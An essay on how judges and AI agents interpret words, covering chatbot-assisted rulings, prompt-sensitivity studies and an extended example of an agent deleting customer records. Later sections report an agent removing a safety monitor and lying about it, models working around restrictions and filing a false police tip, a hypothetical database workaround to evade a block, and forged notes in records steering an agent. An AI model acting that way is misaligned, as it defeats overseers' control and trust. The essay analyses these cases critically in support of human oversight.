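| Whether the trampoline is landscaping | Closest to a decision | The answer applied the policy to the facts, though Newsom did not adopt it |
| What "physically restrained" means | Evidence of how people speak | Newsom looked for what thirty answers had in common |
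| Whether the hot car would harm a dog | An expert's opinion | Deahl used ChatGPT to check a fact about heat and dogs |
| What the old Dodge was worth | An argument judged on its merits | Shanker's point holds even if the price was wrong |

No judge treated a chatbot's answer as preemptive. *Deleon* shows this especially clearly because the judges did treat earlier decisions that way. All three set aside their own reading of "physically restrained" to follow decisions they disagreed with, and thirty chatbot answers supporting their reading did not change Deleon's sentence. In *Snell*, the insurer won although ChatGPT's answer favoured Snell. Deahl thought the trial evidence was enough to convict Ross without ChatGPT, and he called his use of it "color commentary".

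The answers could still have weight because of their source, and in Newsom's opinions they did. Newsom printed ChatGPT's definition of "landscaping" in an appendix because it came from ChatGPT. The same definition from his clerk would have been one more person's impression, hardly worth an appendix. Deahl claimed less for the answers he got, but he would have had no reason to mention that the chatbot agreed with him if he had thought it worthless as a source. Howard was right that nobody had delegated a decision, but a judge who makes every decision herself can still give a chatbot's word more weight than it deserves.

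Citing chatbots also makes it easier for the next judge to cite them. Newsom expected many readers to call his proposal heresy, but in August 2026 the bar journal Colorado Lawyer described chatbots as "a useful tool, albeit subject to error and bias". That sounds much like what Schauer calls an optional authority.

In *Snell*, Newsom published the models' answers even though they went against his gut feeling about the photographs. He was also the only one of these judges to ask more than one company's model.

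### Nine ways to ask the same question

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that people who favour using language models for interpretation expect them to be cheap, and more accurate and consistent than a judge with a dictionary. The claim of consistency has turned out to be the easiest to attack.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on 138 short insurance disputes. More than 1,300 Americans had already given their opinions on these disputes, about thirty for each. The models received every dispute in nine phrasings. One asked whether John was covered, "yes or no", another reversed this to "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that he was covered. Only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute produced the same verdict under every phrasing. With the plainest phrasing, three models each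 gave the same verdict in all 138 disputes.

These figures make Newsom's method look worse than it was. Most of the models were much smaller than the ones he used, and one phrasing asked whether the model disagreed that John was *not* covered, which would confuse many people. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 of the 138 disputes.

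But a lawyer needs only one phrasing that works. In 133 of the disputes, either side could have found a question that made GPT-4 agree with it. Newsom anticipated this objection. He noted that lawyers can shop for dictionaries too, and he recommended trying several prompts and models and reporting the full range of answers. That is good advice for a judge, but a lawyer who has tried nine phrasings has every reason to put only the best one in her brief. The other side can still run its own prompts, as Deahl did with the Dodge.

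Jonathan Choi had already found similar instability in his study of models as legal interpreters. As Purushothama and colleagues describe it, he took five contract disputes, had Claude 3.5 reword each one 2,000 times, and found that the answers of various models were highly sensitive to the wording. Some rewordings changed the question substantially, so a few of the changed answers may have been justified. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues tested Newsom's own two questions and showed that small edits could produce the opposite answers. They were trying to produce failures, so their results show that manipulation is possible but not how often a question asked in good faith gets an unreliable answer. Waldon and Schneider also worked on the insurance study.

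One reply is that the tests themselves cause much of the instability. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that models look far more sensitive to phrasing when researchers score them by the probability of particular words or require a rigid format. The differences shrank when another model judged what each answer meant. These tests were not about law. The insurance study did score the probability of the first word, but its researchers compared this with reading the full answers by hand and found the probability scoring more robust.

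The models' accuracy is harder to judge. GPT-4 matched the majority of people asked in 83 percent of the disputes, using its best phrasing and a cut-off that the researchers set knowing the people's answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61 percent. In one dispute that GPT-4 got wrong, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of *water*. Only 17 percent of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4's answer strongly favoured coverage.

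Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, used disputes from real cases and got almost the same figure. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78 percent of the disputes, and on 83 percent of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. Martínez concluded that the models tracked ordinary opinion at least as well as the courts did. Purushothama and colleagues, however, think a judge should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong.

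Martínez makes the more useful comparison for a judge deciding whether to consult a model, because the judge's alternative is her own sense of the word and a dictionary, and those are wrong quite often too. Some of GPT-4's apparent mistakes may also be due to who happened to take part in the survey. If 55 percent of all English speakers would call a loss covered, a sample of thirty still has nearly a one in four chance of producing a majority the other way. The insurance study also suggests a third option, asking thirty people. The original survey did this online for 138 disputes, which counts against Newsom's dismissal of surveys as wildly impractical.

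All of these results, like Newsom's *Deleon* answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, come from models that are now old. Purushothama and colleagues report a follow-up study in which Petersen and others tested GPT-5 and collected new opinions from people. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its answers were fairly steady across phrasings but still didn't match people's well. If later models are similar, Newsom's thirty queries would be less useful now than they were in 2024, because repeating a question can show that a model's answers vary but not that they are consistently wrong about how people talk.

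The mismatch may come from what the models have learned. Newsom assumed that they learn how people *use* words, but Purushothama and colleagues think they more likely repeat what people say *about* words in dictionaries, textbooks and online forums. If so, a judge who looks up "landscaping" in Webster's and then asks ChatGPT may be counting Webster's twice, just as Dr Okafor risked counting the shadow on the X-ray twice.

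### Good reasons after a "Yes"

A judge could try to avoid these problems by ignoring the chatbot's verdict and considering only its arguments. Purushothama and colleagues mention a proposal by Waldon's group for "dialectical AI", and that proposal also does not assume that the system has good judgment.

This works well when the judge can check the whole argument. If ChatGPT, rather than the Seafood Office, had pointed Judge Marsh to the section on "thawed" fish, she could have looked it up, and it would have persuaded her just as much.

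Suppose ChatGPT adds that in 1958 ordinary shoppers called fish frozen as soon as any ice formed in it. The judge can't easily check that. If a historian had told her this and also pointed her to the section on thawing, she might reason that someone careful enough to find the section was probably careful about the shoppers too. That inference depends on the historian having reached his conclusion through the reasons he gives, and it is doubtful that a chatbot does so.

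ChatGPT answered the trampoline question with "Yes", followed by an explanation. Chatbots like this one produce text one piece at a time, with each piece depending on those before it, so the "Yes" came from some calculation inside the model and not from the explanation written after it. The explanation may describe that calculation accurately, or it may just be the kind of thing people write after "Yes". Deahl's three law clerks also asked ChatGPT his question about the dog, and each got "Yes" followed by slightly different wording.

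Newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not determine the answer. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested GPT 5.4 on freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model went through the court's four-step test in nearly every case, even when the prompt didn't describe the steps. But the study attributes the model's accuracy to one outcome being more common than the other, not to the legal test. Suppose the court finds a violation in 80 of 100 cases. A model could write a respectable four-step analysis every time, always find a violation, and be right 80 times, even if the analysis never affected its answer.

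Human judges don't always give their real reasons either. *Judge AI* (2026) compared explanations by a GPT model with those that judges and law students had given in an earlier experiment. Sympathy seemed to influence the judges' decisions, but they avoided mentioning it. In three cases, a judge reversed a conviction after giving reasons that pointed towards upholding it. GPT cited precedent and statute more often than the judges or the students did, and it never mentioned policy, although 16 percent of the judges and 63 percent of the students did. The explanations alone suggest that GPT followed the law most strictly, but the judges' explanations also made them look stricter than they were.

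A judge's published reasons at least constrain her court, because it is supposed to treat similar cases alike. Shanker could therefore cite the old Dodge case against Deahl, and Deahl had to explain why the two cases were different. Nobody can hold ChatGPT to the reasons it gave in another chat.

Judge Marsh can make up for some of this by opening a new chat and asking for the best argument that "frozen" means frozen solid. If that argument is just as good, ChatGPT's earlier support for the Office's reading should count for very little, and she has two arguments to weigh for herself.

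## An AI agent's reading of its instructions

Judge Newsom could read ChatGPT's answer about the trampoline and ignore it, because the chatbot had only produced text. An AI agent can also search a firm's files, send emails and delete things. It has to interpret an instruction before carrying it out, and it may finish the work before anyone checks its interpretation.

On Tuesday Owen, the manager in Ruth's office, tells the firm's AI agent, "Clear out old customer records by Friday." Owen is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. The agent takes "old" to mean that the customer has been inactive for two years, which covers 3,000 of the firm's 10,000 records, and "clear out" to mean delete. Both readings are sensible, but "old" could also have meant inactive for five years, and "clear out" could have meant move to an archive. Forty of the 3,000 records belong to customers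 whose guarantees are still running, and the firm needs those records to tell whether a claim is genuine.

### Five grants of authority

Owen could give the agent's reading any of five kinds of authority.

| Authority | What the agent does | What Owen must check | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Asks what he means, and waits | What each question takes for granted | Questions pile up, and Friday passes if he is away |
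| Argument only | Proposes a reading and gives reasons | Every reason | It leaves out a reason on the other side |
| Source-based weight | Proposes a reading, which counts for more because of its record | The reasons and the record | He counts his own opinion twice |
| A presumption | Acts on its reading unless he objects | A summary, in time to object | He notices the mistake too late |
| The final word | Acts on its reading even if he objects | Its general record, before he grants the authority | He can't correct it |

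Making the agent ask before it acts seems safest. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI paper, gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that was supposed to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and instead bought a plane ticket to Japan. The company running the assistant could have prevented this by requiring explicit approval for every action, and the user could have refused to let it buy anything.

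But the agent can't ask about every word. "Customer" might include people who only wanted a quote, and "by Friday" might or might not include Friday. The agent has to do some interpreting before it can decide which doubts to ask about, just as Judge Marsh had to interpret "frozen" before she could call it ambiguous. The wording of the question matters too. If the agent asks, "Shall I delete the 3,000 inactive customers?", Owen may say yes without learning that "inactive" means two years.

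If the agent is only allowed to argue, it might point out that the firm's privacy notice promises to erase customers' details two years after their last purchase. Owen can check the notice himself, as Ruth could check the order form. But he may not learn that another policy tells staff to keep guarantee records, because the agent didn't mention it. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions, so the agent may have misread Owen's instruction even if its argument convinced him.

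The purpose of source-based weight is less obvious here. Judge Marsh had no way to ask the Congress of 1958 what it meant by "frozen", but Owen gave this instruction himself and can usually remember what he meant, so the agent is badly placed to correct him. It may know much more than he does about the records, though. If it has found that only one in 200 customers comes back after two years away, Owen can reasonably rely on the figure without recounting. He should therefore give some extra weight to its claims about the customers but very little to its claims about his intentions. He should also ask where the agent got the two years. If it took them from an email he wrote in the spring, treating its reading as confirmation of his hunch would mean counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with their X-rays.

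A presumption saves Owen more time. The agent tells him on Tuesday afternoon what it plans to do, and does it on Thursday night if it hears nothing. His silence may mean that he agrees, or only that he hasn't read the message. If he checks 50 of the 3,000 records, he has only about an even chance of seeing any of the forty with guarantees. Checking 200 raises the chance to about 94 percent but takes an hour and forty minutes, at half a minute each. Asking the agent how many customers have guarantees would be quicker, but he would have to think of guarantees first.

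Owen can rebut the presumption only while somebody can still undo the work. If the agent archives the records and deletes them three months later, a few customers will probably have rung about their guarantees before the deletion. If it deletes them on Thursday night, its decision about those forty people is final, whatever authority Owen thought he had granted.

Owen should be able to rebut the presumption just by saying, "That isn't what I meant," even if the agent's reading was the more natural one. Many appeal courts, by contrast, keep an earlier decision unless it was clearly wrong. The presumption applies only when Owen says nothing, so once he speaks, it doesn't replace any of his reasons.

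### An interpreter who works for the author

If the agent had the final word on what its instructions meant, it could keep deleting after Owen told it he meant the archive. Benjamin Hoadly, the Bishop of Bangor, made the general point in a sermon to George I in 1717. Whoever has an "absolute authority" to interpret laws, he said, is "truly the Law-giver", and the person who first wrote or spoke them is not. Hoadly was arguing that Christ had left no such interpreters behind, so he mainly had clergymen in mind, though lawyers usually quote the remark about judges. Clergymen were supposed to be the lawgiver's servants, and the agent is in much the same position.

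Owen might try to regain control with a clearer instruction, such as "Archive them, don't delete them." But however carefully he words it, it can affect the records only through the agent's interpretation. The agent might take "archive" to mean keeping a list of names and dates and discarding the rest, and if its readings are final, he can't correct this either.

Legislatures face a version of this problem, and most people accept that courts have the last word on what a statute means. But a statute is addressed to the public, so the fish shop in Seattle needs to know what it may sell, and a judge can protect it from an official who later decides that the words meant something else. Edith, like a judge, was settling a dispute between two people who couldn't settle it themselves. Owen has no dispute with his agent. Its job is to do what he wants done, and he is just down the corridor, so it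 can ask him what he meant.

Human employees also have to interpret instructions, and the law gives them some protection. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an agent has authority to do what he reasonably understands his principal to want. A temp who deleted the 3,000 records on a reasonable reading of his instructions would have a good answer to Owen's complaint, unless he kept deleting after Owen had explained what he meant. The rule lets a subordinate act on his own reading of an instruction until its author clarifies it.

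### Would Owen do better to accept the reading?

The agent's reading has authority under Raz's normal justification thesis only if Owen would conform better to his reasons by accepting it than by checking it himself. His reasons include getting on with his other work, so the time checking would take counts against it.

Suppose the agent reads 96 of every 100 instructions as Owen would want, and his checks would raise this to 99. Each check costs £3 of his time. Checking 100 instructions therefore costs £300 and prevents three mistakes, which is worthwhile only if the average mistake costs more than £100. When the agent is formatting a report, a mistake costs a few pounds, so he should accept its reading. When it is deleting customers, a mistake may cost thousands. The agent can therefore pass the test for reports and fail it for deletions, even if it is equally reliable at both.

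Passing might not be enough to give an agent authority over Owen. On Raz's later view, an agent that only knows more about the records than Owen does would have a claim to be believed but not to be obeyed, like Helen with the index fund.

Raz meant his independence condition for personal choices such as careers and friendships, and whether "old" means 24 months or 25 isn't that kind of choice. But a manager also has decisions at work that he shouldn't delegate. The firm made Owen responsible for its customers' guarantees, and a customer who loses one is entitled to an explanation from somebody who decided that it should happen. I think it's fair to extend Raz's condition in this way, from a person's own life to the duties of his job. The agent would then be free to choose the cut-off date but not to destroy the only proof of a guarantee.

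A good record doesn't remove this objection. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that when AI systems govern the public, people ask by what right the system decides and how they can challenge it, as well as whether its decisions are accurate. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean what people subject to a power believe about it. That is closer to authority in fact than to what Raz was trying to explain, so the argument can't settle whether Owen *ought* to defer. It does show that the forty customers need a review by someone who can correct the mistake, which is hard to provide when the agent has deleted the evidence.

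Under the knowability condition, Owen must be able to find out how reliable the agent is. Suppose it has done 20 deletion jobs for him without a mistake. An agent that misreads one in ten would still have a 12 percent chance of a record that good. The models also don't stay the same for long. OpenAI began to release GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and plans to retire it from ordinary use in ChatGPT on December 23, according to an announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A firm that built up a record for that model over the autumn will have to start again with its successor.

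Owen can't rely on asking the agent how it reached its reading, either. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, accepts that publishing a model's principles makes its general rules easier to examine, but points out that the reasoning behind a particular decision often stays hidden. The agent's account of what it did may also be false. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions OpenAI's disclosure in October that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. If Owen wants to know what happened to his records, he should check a log that the agent can't edit.

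### Working around a restriction

Suppose the customer database blocks the agent from deleting anyone whose guarantee is still running. The agent could stop and tell Owen. Or it could copy the 7,000 records it means to keep into a new database and delete the old one. It would then finish by Friday, but it would have treated the block as a technical fault when it was a sign of what the firm allows.

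This is a realistic worry. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

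The model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. In a case like that, Owen would have gained little from a presumption he could rebut by Thursday.

The report is a list of the cases that Anthropic found, so it can't show how often agents do this. It also doesn't establish how much of the behaviour is misinterpretation. A model might read a restriction as narrower than it was, or understand it correctly and get around it anyway. Owen would find it hard to tell which had happened. The more authority he has given the agent to interpret his instructions, the more easily it can pass off disobedience as interpretation. Nora could have done the same by arguing that "the repair" did not include the pump.

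### What the developers ask for

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including how to handle unclear instructions. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it last revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to "human intent and oversight".

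*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes changes under which a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to satisfy each plausible reading, and it should check with the person if they might not endorse the request on reflection. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may tell Owen that he is about to make a mistake, but it should then let him make it. It also must not get around a prohibition by acting indirectly or giving the job to another agent, which would rule out the trick with the new database.

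Since September 2025, the Spec has also covered limits on what agents may do. OpenAI compared the agent to a consultant, who works within a scope agreed with the client, and told models to prefer reversible actions and to disclose irreversible ones. Mowshowitz regrets that the October revision let users override the rule about side effects, although this may change little in practice.

Under these rules, it seems the agent should archive Owen's 3,000 customers, let him know, and ask before deleting anyone. That amounts to a presumption about the archive and no authority over deletion. But Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples, several principles lead to the same answer, so the examples don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. If so, models get the least help with instructions that are hard to interpret.

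Anthropic takes a more general approach in *Claude's Constitution*, which it published in January 2026 and calls the final authority on its vision for Claude. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid delaying the work, such as keeping its choices clear and reversible. But Anthropic thinks stopping for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action, which again gives Claude more reason to ask before deleting something than before archiving it.

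The constitution needs interpreting too, and Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, given its text, the explanations in it and Anthropic's broader intentions. This resembles the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should read the law so that it makes the best sense as a whole. It gives Claude a good deal of room for interpretation. OpenAI's models have some room too, since *Our approach to the Model Spec* directs them to the Spec's preamble when it is unclear how the Spec applies. In both cases, the model is the first to interpret a document meant to limit its own interpretation. Hoadly's problem doesn't quite arise, because the company can rewrite the document and retrain the model if it dislikes the model's reading.

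Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct is stricter. It ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). If the database blocked the deletion of the guarantee records, Microsoft's model should stop and miss Owen's deadline. Owen could check this requirement more easily than a request for good judgment, since he only needs to find out whether the agent stopped. The requirement would not help him if no rule blocked the deletion and the agent had misunderstood "old".

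None of the three companies gives the model the final say when it disagrees with its principal. But their documents are better evidence of what the companies want than of what their models do. Microsoft has not yet used its draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide its models from 2027. Constantin quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not live up to its constitution.

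### Borrowing methods from judges

Some researchers think models could interpret instructions better by using methods courts have developed over centuries. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey these proposals in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They see a close parallel between law and AI, since judges and officials also have to apply general instructions to cases the drafters didn't foresee.

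A textualist agent would look for the ordinary meaning of Owen's words and might well conclude that clearing out a record means deleting it. A purposivist agent would ask what he wanted to achieve. If he wants a tidy list before the firm moves to new software on Friday, archiving works as well as deleting and is safer. An agent could also rely on precedent, as in the proposals to give models a collection of earlier decisions to reason from. If Owen told it to clear out old suppliers in March and was happy when it archived them, that is good evidence of how he uses the phrase.

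Judges also use rules of thumb called canons. One is that a specific provision prevails over a general one, so an old instruction to keep guarantee records for as long as the guarantee lasts would still apply after Tuesday's general order to clear out old records. Kolt and colleagues report a proposal to use such tools to interpret ambiguous principles in Anthropic's earlier training documents. But a clever interpreter can usually find a canon to support the result it has already reached. In 1950 the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn paired dozens of canons with others that supported the opposite result.

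Courts need these methods partly because they can't ask the legislature what it meant. The agent can usually ask Owen, so for a question like "archive or delete" the methods are mainly useful for noticing that there are two readings. They are more useful when nobody can ask the author in time, or when the document has thousands of readers, as a model's constitution does. Abiri proposes that the public help write such a constitution and that AI courts decide particular cases under it. Developers would then use the decisions in training, so neither the company nor the model would have final authority over what the constitution means.

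### The case for letting some readings stand

Owen can't read everything, so he shouldn't keep all the authority for himself. Suppose the agent carries out 400 instructions a day for his department, each with one unclear word. If he took two minutes to consider each one, he would need more than 13 hours a day. In practice he would start approving whatever appeared on his screen, and the agent would be making the decisions in his name.

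Sometimes Owen would also be too slow to answer. An agent that watches for fraud may have a few seconds to decide whether "unusual payments" includes a £4,000 order from a new address, and if it waits for him, the money will be gone before he replies.

Both problems give Owen a reason to decide in advance which kinds of reading he will accept without reopening them. This is a limited form of preemption, and the argument for it is the same as for the accountant who added up Nora's takings. Owen can still act when a mistake is obvious, such as when the agent reports that it has archived 9,800 of the 10,000 customers.

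Owen also has no view on some questions. He may never have considered whether two years should run from a customer's last order or last delivery. The agent then has to choose, much as an agency does when Congress leaves a term for it to define. Suppose it tells the sales staff that "old" means no order since December 1, 2024. Ruth would have preferred three years, but if she and her colleagues keep different lists of current customers, nobody will know whom to write to. She should use the agent's date rather than act on her own preference. The date binds her because Owen put the agent in charge of the job, and Owen can change the date whenever he likes.

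The hardest case for Owen's control is when he isn't the only principal. In January the finance director told the agent to keep all sales records for six years, for tax purposes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises OpenAI's ranking for some conflicts, in which OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those, and users direct the work within both. But Owen and the finance director may both be users. If Owen could overrule any reading he disliked, he could tell the agent that "sales records" doesn't include customer records, and the finance director's instruction would mean whatever Owen wanted.

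So the agent should sometimes be able to resist him. It should keep the records, tell them both why, and refer the question to someone senior to both. Until that person answers, the agent's reading preempts Owen's, since he may not act on his own view of what the finance director meant. This narrow authority ends when a human with the right to decide does so, and it lets the agent insist on keeping a record but never on destroying one.

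Keeping data can do harm. The firm promised customers in its privacy notice that it would erase their details after two years, and an agent that kept them indefinitely would break that promise. Keeping them for a few days in an archive that nobody can open except to answer the question does much less damage, and the senior manager can still order the deletion on Monday.

The same limit helps with instructions found in the records themselves. Suppose one customer's file contains the note "Do not delete: court case". Since October 2025, OpenAI has allowed its models to give such material some implicit authority if doing so fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. But Owen may not know who wrote the note, and OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties among the main risks to its models. If the agent obeys the note and it turns out to be forged, the firm has kept one useless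 record over the weekend. Obeying a forged "Delete this customer" note could do real harm, so the agent should give such a note no authority and show it to Owen.
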